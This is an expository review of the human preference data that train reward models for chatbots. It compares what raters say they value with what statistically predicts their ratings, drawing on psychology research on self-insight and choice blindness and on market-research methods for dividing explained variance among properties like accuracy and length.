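# Stated and revealed criteria in the human preference data that train reward models

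## What raters say and what their ratings show

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses. Chatbot developers use the scores as a stand-in for human judgement. During training, the chatbot's language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. To build the reward model, a company or research group pays raters (many papers call them annotators or labellers) to compare or score responses, keeps their verdicts as preference data, and trains the reward model to predict those verdicts.

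*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. Raters first rank responses by some criterion. The designers then combine the rankings where several raters judged the same response, build a reward model from the result, and use it to fine-tune the language model. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons, but they depend on the same data.

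Raters can say what they value in a response, and an analyst can work out from their ratings which properties correlate with high ratings. The two answers often differ, and it is then unclear which to believe or whether they are about the same thing.

### From a choice to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT is an early example of a language model trained this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, so about 33,000 prompts produced several times as many comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

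In more recent collections, raters also explain their judgments. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public Nvidia dataset with over 40,000 samples and more than 6,400 raters. Each rater chose among seven options (response 1 or response 2 is slightly better, better or much better, or neither is valid) and justified the choice in one or two sentences. Three to five people judged every pair, and the team averaged the three verdicts that agreed most. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that handles images as well as text, describes raters who compare several responses on a five-point scale, flag problems such as invented facts, and explain them in detail.

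Most of this detail drops out before training. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, reports that almost everyone reduces the judgements to pairs with one chosen and one rejected response. The usual bridge from such pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the basis of the most common objective for reward models:

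P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the reward model's score for response A to a given prompt, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 that a rater picks A. A lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88 and three points 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a single score has no meaning on its own, and adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

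To fit the reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. For each pair of responses, they compute a loss, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjust the model's parameters to lower the average loss. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 when it scores two points lower, so the pairs that the model ranks wrongly affect the parameters most. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), another textbook, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

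The loss uses only the two responses' scores and which one the rater preferred, not the rater's reason. If three raters pick A over B, one because A is correct, one because B is rude, and one because A is longer and looks thorough, they produce three identical training records. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to mark whether each response invented facts, gave harmful advice or failed to follow the instruction, but the reward model's loss used only the rankings. Wang and colleagues train their conventional reward models with a scaled variant of the same loss, which also doesn't use the written justifications.

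Preference data preserves some information about raters' reasons indirectly. Over thousands of pairs, a reward model learns whatever tends to separate preferred responses from rejected ones. If raters mostly choose on correctness, that will include signs of correctness. It may also include length, tone and layout, which Lambert lists alongside honesty and helpfulness among the things a reward model compresses into one number. The fitting procedure does not distinguish a property that raters cared about from one that happened to accompany it.

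Some papers do use raters' written reasons. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a generative reward model, one that writes out a judgement before it gives a verdict, partly on Nvidia's data. It uses the human-written rationales in a held-out portion of that data to evaluate the judging process. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) adds raters' reasons to the binary labels used in training. Lambert thinks written feedback carries more information but is harder to collect, and that developers do not use it much.

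### What raters say

A "stated criterion" can be any of four things, which differ in who is speaking and about what.

Instructions are the most common form of stated criteria. In the excerpt it published, OpenAI told raters to look for responses that are helpful, truthful and harmless, and under "helpful" it warned against overly long or rambling answers. Ouyang and colleagues changed the priorities during the project, telling raters to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Instructions express the developer's criteria, and a rater may follow them, misread them or substitute her own without saying so. Coyne calls it "extension" when raters apply the designers' judgement to new cases. This requires raters and designers to mean the same thing by the same words, which is doubtful for a word like "helpful". Ghafouri,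 Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable.

Importance ratings are closer to a rater's own view. The main public source is PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) present in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They deliberately gave their 1,500 participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. Before talking to any model, participants used a slider to rate their agreement with statements such as "It is important that an AI language model produces factual and informative responses". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed these answers for 1,396 of the participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 89.6 for helpfulness and 88.7 for factuality, against 54.2 for reflecting the participant's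 own values. Participants could rate everything as important, and 33 of them gave all seven attributes in the analysis the same score. Chen and colleagues therefore rely mainly on relative priorities, meaning how far each attribute is above or below a person's own average. The questionnaire did not ask about length.

Some raters also give reasons for individual choices. After each conversation, PRISM participants rated statements like "I chose this response because it was well-written" on a slider from very unimportant to very important. Nvidia's dataset includes short written justifications. Each reason is about one response relative to the alternatives on the screen, so it can differ from a person's general priorities without contradicting them. For example, someone who cares most about accuracy may choose on style when all four answers are accurate. Kirk and colleagues found only weak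 correlations between PRISM participants' reasons and their earlier importance ratings, and suggested that the conversation, the models or the design of the task might be responsible.

Raters also make requests in their own words, such as "make it shorter". At the end of each conversation, PRISM asked participants what an ideal interaction would have looked like and what was missing. Using text-matching rules, Chen and colleagues detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer or more detailed answers from 24%. A check by an independent coder suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests, so the true shares are probably higher. These requests usually name something that anyone can count, which makes them easier to compare with ratings than a criterion like "factual and informative".

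### What ratings show

A revealed criterion is a property of responses that statistically predicts raters' judgements. In economics, "revealed preference" refers to a set of assumptions that let an analyst infer people's preferences from their choices. "Revealed" has a weaker sense here, because a property can predict ratings without raters preferring it or even noticing it. Kirk and colleagues avoid the economists' term for PRISM ratings and write "contextual preference".

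Analysts express a revealed criterion as a weight, usually estimated by regression. The weight is roughly the number of rating points associated with a given increase in one property when the others stay the same. Its meaning depends on the kind of property used in the calculation.

It may be a measured feature, which a program computes from the text without asking anyone. Chen and colleagues computed twelve, including word count, the number of list and heading lines, and the frequency of phrases typical of refusals. Such features are easy to compute and repeatable, and a developer who learns that lists attract high ratings knows exactly what to look for in the data.

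An attribute may also be perceived, meaning that the rater scores how factual, helpful or safe a response is. PRISM has such scores for the response that each participant rated highest at the start of a conversation. MultiPref, a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, has separate preferences for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness alongside each overall choice. Perceived attributes are useful because they match the terms people use to state their criteria. But the same person gives both the attribute score and the overall rating, often minutes apart, and a general liking for a response can influence both (a halo effect). A large weight on perceived helpfulness also doesn't identify what in the text made the response seem helpful.

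Analysts sometimes try to avoid relying on perceptions of an attribute by using a text proxy, a feature of the text that stands for the attribute. For example, to approximate "factual and informative", Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words per hundred words, excluding capitals at the start of a sentence. This count rises with the density of dates, names and figures in a response, whether or not they are correct.

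### A rater who says accuracy matters most

A rater might score accuracy at 95 out of 100 on the importance questionnaire, higher than any other criterion, and then rate several hundred responses. If an analyst regressed her ratings on length, formatting and a proxy for accuracy like the one above, length might predict her ratings best, while the accuracy proxy predicted almost nothing.

A rater who says she values accuracy but gives long answers high marks appears not to know that length influences her. If so, her questionnaire answers are a poor guide to her ratings, and better instructions may not help much, because she already believes she is judging accuracy.

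Alternatively, she may be using length as a sign of accuracy. She cannot check most of the claims, and a longer answer has more detail and looks better informed, so she infers that it is more likely to be right. In that case, she has correctly stated what she is looking for, and the weight on length reflects how she judges it. The PRISM data give this some support. Chen and colleagues found that participants saw longer responses as more factual and informative, with a standardised association of 0.09. That is small, but no other feature they measured was more strongly associated with perceived factuality. A long answer can still be wrong, however, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes a similar problem with confidence, which a rater may reward even when the answer is wrong.

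Or the analyst's measure of accuracy may be poor. Word count measures length almost perfectly, but a count of numbers and names captures little of what the rater means by accuracy. The rater might check facts carefully and reward correct answers, and the regression would still give accuracy a weight near zero. In PRISM, the association between this proxy and participants' own perception of factuality was 0.01, and the associations for the helpfulness and safety proxies were just as close to zero.

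These explanations can all be partly true of the same person. The PRISM figures are averages over more than a thousand people, so they cannot show which explanations apply to any one of them. An experimenter could test this by padding a response with sentences that add no information and seeing how a rater's scores change. If her rating rises but her view of the response's accuracy doesn't change, she is rewarding length itself. If both rise, she is probably treating length as a sign of accuracy, and the effect should shrink once she has a reliable fact-check beside the text. To find out whether the measure was at fault, the analyst could replace the count of names and numbers with an expert's verdict on each response and rerun the regression.

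A questionnaire records the criteria a rater reports, and a regression identifies what predicts her ratings, but neither establishes what causes them. The reward model is fitted to the same comparisons whatever the cause. If long answers tended to win those comparisons, the model will tend to give long answers higher scores, even on prompts where they are no more accurate than short ones.

All of this assumes that she has a settled criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that this is true in general. They argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, or answer without having any view, especially on value-laden questions. When they excluded highly inconsistent raters from two datasets, one of them PRISM, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Judging which of two answers is more accurate is more concrete than judging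 harm, so our rater may well be more consistent than those raters, but it is worth checking her consistency before reading much into her weights.

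## How far people can report what drives their judgements

Psychologists were comparing people's judgements with their accounts of those judgements decades before people began rating chatbot responses. They modelled how a judge uses the information available to her, and developed a way to estimate, without asking her, how much weight she gives each piece.

### The lens model and policy capturing

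In Egon Brunswik's lens model (1952), a judge uses cues she can observe to infer something she can't, as when a rater takes an answer's length as a sign of its accuracy. Every cue has two weights, one for how well it predicts accuracy and one for how much the rater relies on it. If long answers are only slightly more accurate and she relies heavily on length, she will predictably overestimate the accuracy of long answers.

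Policy capturing estimates how much a rater relies on each cue. The analyst gives her many cases in which the cues vary, records her judgement of each, and regresses the judgements on the cues. To test her self-insight, the analyst also asks her to estimate the weights she used, for instance by dividing 100 points among the cues. Suppose she gives 60 points to names and dates, 30 to clear layout and 10 to length, while the regression gives shares of 30, 25 and 45. She is about right on layout but badly underestimates her reliance on length.

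A 1964 equation by Tucker splits a judge's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

Here r_a is the correlation between her judgements and the truth. R_e measures how well the cues predict the truth, and R_s how well the same cues predict her judgements. A low R_s usually means she applies her weights inconsistently. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, so it reaches 1 when her weights match the true ones. C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It rises above zero when she uses informative cues that the analyst left out, or uses the measured ones non-linearly.

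Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. (The 2008 journal version has 249 tasks.) On average, judgements correlated 0.55 with the truth. Matching (G) averaged 0.81, consistency (R_s) 0.80 and the predictability of the task (R_e) 0.79. The product of these three is 0.51, so the term with C adds little. The typical judge had weights fairly close to the right ones but applied them inconsistently. A regression that applied each judge's own weights consistently would have reached 0.64. A reward model is also a model of its judges, and it may average out some of their inconsistency in the same way, but it would keep any systematic overweighting of a cue.

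AI responses are probably a hard case. Matching, the correlation between the predictions of a linear model of the judge and a linear model of the outcome, averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more, and a page of text has dozens. C, the correlation between the two models' errors, averaged 0.03 when researchers gave judges the cue values and 0.13 when judges had to work them out themselves. Karelaia and Hogarth take this to mean that the judges used information missing from the researchers' models. An analyst who regresses ratings on word counts and list items could also miss information that raters used.

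In the meta-analysis, judges used cues better after learning how the cues related to the truth. Telling them which weights they had been using did not help, nor did telling them the outcome of each case. If this carries over to rating AI responses, showing a rater that she favours long answers will improve her accuracy less than showing her how weakly length is related to correctness.

These statistics do not measure self-insight, because Karelaia and Hogarth did not compare captured weights with reported ones. A judge could be accurate and consistent but unable to describe how she judges. Chen and colleagues cite Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) and Reilly and Doherty (1992) for the conclusion that people have partial insight into their own judgements, and that how much they seem to have depends on how researchers measure it. They add that a poor match between captured and reported weights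 does not necessarily mean poor insight. Apart from the problem of poor proxies, the judge may have been inconsistent and so had no stable weights to report.

### Where people's explanations come from

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) offers a theory of why people's reports of what drives their judgements go wrong and why they are still often right.

In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often cannot say accurately what influenced a judgement. In one study, presented to shoppers as a consumer survey, they asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody gave its position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewers raised the possibility. In another study, 81 students memorised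 pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name, among other things, a detergent. Learning the related pairs doubled the share of target answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked to explain a judgement, they work out what would plausibly cause such a judgement and report that, rather than consulting a memory of how they reached it. The best evidence for this is an experiment that Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once, and the hard solution was to turn one into a pendulum. When Maier casually set a cord swinging, stumped participants typically got the idea within 45 seconds, but fewer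 than a third of them credited the hint, even under persistent questioning. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, a cue that he had shown to be useless, and all of them said that this cue had helped and the swinging cord had not.

From this they conclude that correct reports also come from plausible theories rather than from looking inward. A diner who says she disliked a restaurant because of the noise may well be right, but on this view she inferred it from the fact that noise generally puts people off, as a stranger could have done. Reports should therefore be accurate when an influence is both noticeable and a plausible cause, and inaccurate otherwise.

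The conclusion is harder to defend than the claims before it, because correct introspection and a good guess produce the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson support it by comparing participants' reports with the predictions of outside observers. In Latané and Darley's experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger in distress when others were present. Participants denied that the others had affected them, and people who only heard the experiments described also predicted no effect. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), a reply, argues that using this similarity as evidence confounds the test. It also criticises Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research as selective and argues that their new data are undermined by demand characteristics, the hints in a study about how participants should behave. For example, a shopper asked to justify her choice of stockings may well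 feel obliged to give the interviewer a reason.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they add that their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. The stocking study was also unusual because the pairs didn't differ in quality, so something irrelevant had to settle the choice. It doesn't show how much position matters when one pair has a hole in it. The shoppers were in much the same position as a rater comparing two nearly equal answers, but not one comparing a correct answer with an obviously wrong one.

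The theory predicts that raters of AI responses will report accurately on the influence of a refusal or a glaring error, since these are hard to miss and are obvious reasons to mark a response down. It predicts that they will report poorly on the influence of which side of the screen a response was on. Their reports about length could be accurate or inaccurate, since anyone can see length but a rater may not think of it as a reason to call an answer good. Chen and colleagues distinguish between describing an impression and identifying what caused it, and many everyday reports can be accurate in the first sense. A rater who says she chose a response because it was helpful may be describing quite accurately how it struck her, even if she doesn't know which features made it seem helpful.

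### Defending a choice one did not make

In a choice blindness experiment, a researcher secretly swaps the option a person chose for one they rejected, then asks them to explain the choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that when Johansson and colleagues did this with faces in 2005, participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. In later work on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps.

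Wu repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset made by Anthropic. After half of the comparisons, a new page showed a single response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a justification. On four of those ten pages, it was the response that the participant had just rejected. Across the 200 swaps, participants objected 18 times, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. The justifications fall into four groups:

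| Group | What the participant wrote about | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | The fact that this was not the response they chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| Accepted | The swapped response on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Recalled | The response they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Generic | Neither in particular, e.g. "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants who accepted the swapped answer showed choice blindness in the full sense. One participant compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that explained a link with the planet Venus. The next page presented the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as the participant's choice. The participant praised it as specific and accurate, citing a line about brightness that appeared only in that answer.

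The recalled group is larger and harder to interpret. These participants gave reasons for their original choice while a different response was on the screen. Wu interprets this as implicit detection. A more ordinary explanation is that they had just read both responses, knew why they preferred one, and typed the reason without rereading the page. The 91% is therefore the share of swaps to which nobody objected, and participants demonstrably adopted the wrong response in only 21% of cases.

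The design also made objecting difficult. The page didn't label the response as A or B, and it no longer showed the other response. Wu acknowledges that professional platforms often keep both on screen. Participants who felt that something was wrong had to say so in a box intended for something else. Eleven people did so at least once. Another nine never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so 20 of the 50 showed some awareness of it.

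Wu argues that it makes no practical difference whether participants silently noticed the swap, because platforms record labels and not private doubts. But the participants had made their choices before the swap, and an ordinary platform would have stored those choices correctly. The argument therefore applies only if something corrupts the labels, a case that Wu simulates separately. The human experiment shows that people may not catch a recording error, and that a fluent written reason is weak evidence that the writer made the choice it defends. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Testing that would require giving the same people the same pairs again, which Wu leaves to future work.

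Some indirect evidence suggests that the preferences were weak. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They would probably have noticed more swaps if one answer had been good and the other terrible.

Fifty people is also a small sample. The confidence interval of 86.2% to 94.2% treats the 200 swaps as independent, but each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. The 21% is approximate too, because language models sorted the justifications, with a manual check. A second round of model raters then audited the accepted group and reclassified 13 of them. Even if the true figure were half that 21%, developers who collect written reasons would have a problem, because the justifications for undetected swaps did not differ from genuine ones in length or writing time.

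### Whether there is a preference to report

A rater's report can match her captured weights only if she judges in much the same way from one occasion to the next. Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum according to how much of a preference lies behind them. It runs from non-attitudes, where the rater has no view, through constructed preferences, which people form on the spot, to genuine preferences. Constructed preferences carry some information about what a rater cares about, but her answer may change with the occasion or the wording. Measurement artefacts, such as the score of someone who didn't read the response, are a separate category because the fault lies in how the ratings are collected.

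An analyst can't classify a rating from that rating alone, so the diagnostics all depend on asking the same person again under conditions that shouldn't change the answer. The analyst can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two responses, or compare the rater's answers to different items about the same value. Ghafouri and colleagues treat instability over time as a sign of non-attitudes, sensitivity to wording as a sign of constructed preferences, and sensitivity to order as a sign of carelessness.

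The researchers applied the repetition test to PRISM and found 44 cases in which a participant scored an identical response, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart on different occasions. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a real but unsettled view. In one of the constructed preferences, a participant scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54.

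The labels depend on the researchers' view of which content can support a preference. They thought greetings could not, so they labelled every inconsistent score for a greeting a non-attitude. Context could also explain some of the swings. PRISM participants scored opening responses alongside up to three others, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower score next to three good responses than next to three failed ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise that the 44 cases don't show how often people scored consistently, because they include only large disagreements.

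Their broader claim, that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated, probably overstates the problem. The researchers matched the pairs by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 conflicting PRISM pairs that they filtered down to the 44 had the same response text. The other 71 had different responses, which raters are supposed to score differently.

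PluriHarms, in which people score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, gives a cleaner test of whether wording affects judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they judged to make the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of 281 comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Large gaps were rare (5%) for a harmless pair about Goldman Sachs executives and common (24.2%) for a pair about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, where one rater scored one version 100 and the other 0. Raters were therefore least consistent on the kind of request for which developers most need reliable ratings.

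Majority verdicts reversed for 18.6% of prompts, but this result comes from PluriHarms alone and uses a different measure of inconsistency. For each rater, the researchers divided the variance of her scores within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variance expected from a random selection of her scores. A ratio of 1 means that her scores vary as much within a theme as they do across unrelated prompts. Raters with below-median ratios scored prompts an average of 13.19 points higher than those with above-median ratios. The paper's abstract presents this gap between the two halves as the shift that filtering produces, but dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

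To see how the choice of raters affects majority verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the low-ratio half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the high-ratio half reversed it on 11. The headline figure of 18.6% could be 17 of about 91 prompts or all 28 reversals out of about 150. If it combines the two groups, removing the inconsistent raters would by itself reverse only about 11% of the verdicts.

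A high ratio is also a doubtful sign of inconsistency. Each theme contains both mild and severe prompts, so a rater who judges each prompt by its severity will spread her scores widely within a theme, while one who objects to the whole topic will give every prompt a similar high score and look consistent. That could explain why raters with low ratios were also stricter (the correlation between ratio and average harm score was −0.65). The result shows that the choice of raters can change the majority verdict when only five people judge each prompt, but it doesn't establish that the raters with low ratios were the ones with genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

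A developer cannot use background questions to screen for inconsistency, because age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers tested explained almost none of it. Repeating items is a better check and fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job at 50 cents a rating would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats would catch a rater who scores the same greeting 10 and then 100, but not one who consistently reads "helpful" differently from the developer. That rater's answer to a question about whether helpfulness matters to her would still mislead the developer.

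## How regression turns ratings into importance weights

Market researchers have long used the same kind of regression as policy capturing to study customers. They regress overall satisfaction on customers' scores for price, service and other attributes, and call the resulting weights derived importance. An analyst of preference data can borrow their methods, which include several incompatible ways to calculate the percentage of variation in ratings that a property such as length accounts for.

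### What customers say and what their scores predict

A hotel can find out what matters to its guests by asking them to rate the importance of rooms, staff and price, which gives stated importance. Or it can ask only how good each of these was and how satisfied the guests were overall, then estimate how strongly each attribute score predicts satisfaction. Either set of weights can be used in importance-performance analysis, which Pokryshevskaya and Antipov call a workhorse of modern marketing analysis in *A comparison of methods used to measure the importance of service attributes*. This analysis plots each attribute's importance against its performance, so that managers can spot important attributes on which the company does badly.

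Researchers expected stated importance to capture what customers want, and derived importance to capture what makes them satisfied. The two can differ even when customers accurately report what they want. Boating Industry's *The Meaning of "Importance"* credits Myers and Alpert with noticing in 1968 that "important" can describe either an attribute people desire or one that affects what they buy. A boat buyer may insist on a sound hull, but if every boat in the showroom has one, the hull won't affect her choice.

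An article in Quirk's, a market-research magazine, recommends derived importance over stated importance and describes rating patterns as what people do rather than what they say. That overstates the difference, because a customer's rating of the staff is also something she says. The regression only finds which answers go together.

The choice of weights can change the result substantially. In *Stated‐importance versus derived‐importance customer satisfaction measurement*, Chu computed a satisfaction index of 79.1% with stated weights and 57.4% with regression weights, though rooms and employees were most important under both. Derived importance does not always predict better, either. *The value of self-stated attribute importance to overall satisfaction* reports that stated importance predicted overall satisfaction better than statistical techniques such as regression, and that combining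 the two worked better still. This held only for relative importance, and weighting by absolute importance made predictions worse. These results somewhat support Chen and colleagues' decision to rely on PRISM participants' relative priorities.

Other researchers treat the disagreement as informative. *The factor structure of customer satisfaction* (2002) tests Vavra's proposed grid, which combines stated and derived importance to sort attributes into groups with different effects on satisfaction. Researchers can also control the attributes experimentally. *Using conjoint analysis to determine the relative importance of service attributes* describes a method based on nine hypothetical service scenarios. The equivalent for AI responses would be to write versions of an answer that differ only in length, accuracy or layout.

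### One example with two overlapping properties

Suppose a rater has scored several hundred responses, and an expert has separately scored each one for accuracy. Accuracy correlates 0.50 with the rater's scores, and length correlates 0.40 with them. Accurate responses also tend to be long, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and length.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in her ratings that a property accounts for on its own, which is 25% for accuracy and 16% for length. Some of this is the same variance, however, because the two properties overlap. A regression includes both at once:

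rating = b₀ + b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × length + error

Here b₁ is the number of rating points that go with one more point of accuracy when length stays the same, and b₂ is the equivalent for length. The units differ, so analysts often standardise the coefficients. They multiply each b by the standard deviation of its property and divide by the standard deviation of the ratings. With two properties, the standardised coefficients follow directly from the correlations:

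β(accuracy) = (0.50 − 0.70 × 0.40) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.22 / 0.51 = 0.431

β(length) = (0.40 − 0.70 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.70²) = 0.05 / 0.51 = 0.098

Length gets a small weight because most of its correlation with the ratings comes from its association with accuracy. That association alone would produce a correlation of 0.35, so the second numerator is only 0.05 of the observed 0.40.

R², the share of variance that accuracy and length explain together, is the sum of each coefficient times its correlation: 0.431 × 0.50 + 0.098 × 0.40 = 0.255. Accuracy alone explains 0.250, so adding length contributes only 0.005. Length alone explains 0.160, so adding accuracy contributes 0.095. Either property could account for the remaining 0.155, about 61% of R², and we cannot tell from the correlations which one does. Measures of importance differ mainly because they divide this shared variance differently.

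Real surveys can have even more overlap. *Driver Analysis* (2021), a tutorial from the survey-software company Sawtooth Software, uses a study in which 1,284 diners rated a restaurant visit overall and on ten attributes. The attributes' squared correlations with overall satisfaction added up to 188%, although together the attributes explained only 36% of its variance. The variance that each attribute uniquely explained added up to 8%. Only three of the ten coefficients were statistically significant, and the one for cleanliness was negative, which would mean that diners preferred a dirty restaurant. The tutorial's explanation is the halo effect.

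### Dividing the explained variance

Multiplying each criterion's coefficient by its correlation with the ratings gives parts that add up exactly to R². In the example, accuracy gets 0.216 and length 0.039, or 15% of R². Hoffman proposed this measure in 1960 in a paper on clinical judgement rather than customer research. Its weakness is that a part can be negative. If length correlated 0.30 with the ratings instead of 0.40, its coefficient would be −0.098, its share −12% and accuracy's share 112%. Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, rejects the measure for this reason. Its current defenders accept that a negative share is abnormal and that the analyst should find its cause before drawing conclusions.

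Lindeman, Merenda and Gold suggested a different approach in 1980. The analyst adds the properties to the regression one at a time, records how much each raises R², and repeats this for every possible order. A property's share is its average contribution:

share(j) = (1/p!) × Σ [R²(S and j) − R²(S)]

The sum covers all p! orders of the p properties, and S is the set of properties already in the regression when j enters. With two properties there are only two orders. Length adds 0.160 to R² when it enters first and 0.005 when it enters second, so its share is the average, 0.082, or 32% of R². Accuracy adds 0.250 when it enters first and 0.095 when it enters second, so its share is 0.172. Each property's share is therefore the part of R² that it alone explains plus half of the part that the two share.

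This is the same calculation as the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the properties are the players and R² is the winnings. Grömping's *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007) lists the many people who reinvented it. One was Budescu, whose *Dominance Analysis* (1993) starts from a stricter idea, that one property dominates another if it is more useful in every subset regression. With many properties there is often no dominant one, so analysts use "general dominance" instead, which compares average contributions. Zhu and Gu (2022), in *Method Selection and Application for Variable Relative Importance Evaluation*, point out that general dominance gives the same numbers as the Shapley value.

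The calculation needs a regression for every subset of properties. Chen and colleagues' twelve features would require about 4,000, which is easy, but 30 features would require more than a billion. Johnson's relative weights, which he published in 2000, are a faster alternative:

1. Replace the properties with uncorrelated stand-ins that are as close as possible to the originals. In the example, each stand-in correlates 0.926 with its own property and 0.378 with the other.
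2. Regress the ratings on the stand-ins. Because these don't overlap, their squared coefficients divide R² cleanly, into 0.190 for accuracy's stand-in and 0.064 for length's.
3. Return the credit to the original properties in proportion to the squared correlations from the first step. Length gets 0.926² × 0.064 + 0.378² × 0.190 = 0.082.

That equals length's Shapley share. The two methods always agree when there are two properties and usually come close when there are more. *Driver Analysis* takes this agreement as a sign that the methods are valid. Wallard (2015) disagrees in *Using Explained Variance Allocation to analyse Importance of Predictors*, showing that the two-property match is a simple consequence of trigonometry. Methods that split shared variance in nearly the same way will agree even if the split is wrong.

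Feldman's proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) also averages over orders, but gives more weight to orders in which the strongest properties enter first. In the example, this reduces length's share of R² from 32% to 5%. Feldman wanted a property with a coefficient of zero to get no credit, which the Shapley calculation doesn't guarantee. If length correlated exactly 0.35 with the ratings, its coefficient would be zero, but its Shapley share would still be about a quarter.

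| Measure | Accuracy | Length | Length's share | What an analyst can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared correlation | 0.250 | 0.160 | 39% | How well each property predicts the ratings by itself |
| Shapley share or relative weight | 0.172 | 0.082 | 32% | How much each property adds to R² on average, over all orders |
| Standardised coefficient | 0.431 | 0.098 | 19% | How ratings differ between responses that differ in one property only |
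| Coefficient × correlation | 0.216 | 0.039 | 15% | One way to make the parts add up to R² |
| PMVD | 0.242 | 0.013 | 5% | How to divide R² if a zero coefficient must mean zero importance |
| Increase in R² when added last | 0.095 | 0.005 | 5% | How much predictive power the regression would lose without the property |

### Choosing a measure

A developer deciding whether to ask for shorter answers needs the coefficient, preferably in its original units. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for ratings and 150 words for lengths. A standardised coefficient of 0.098 then means that a response 100 words longer scores about 1.3 points higher at the same accuracy. If lengths varied twice as much in another dataset, the standardised coefficient would be about twice as large, even if 100 extra words still added 1.3 points.

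Achen argued in 1982 for using unstandardised coefficients when a property has a natural scale, as word count does. Grömping explains that Achen called this coefficient the property's "theoretical importance", and the coefficient times the property's average its "level importance". With an average length of 250 words, length would contribute about 3.3 points to the average rating. Achen thought the standardised coefficient measured "dispersion importance", which was not usually of interest.

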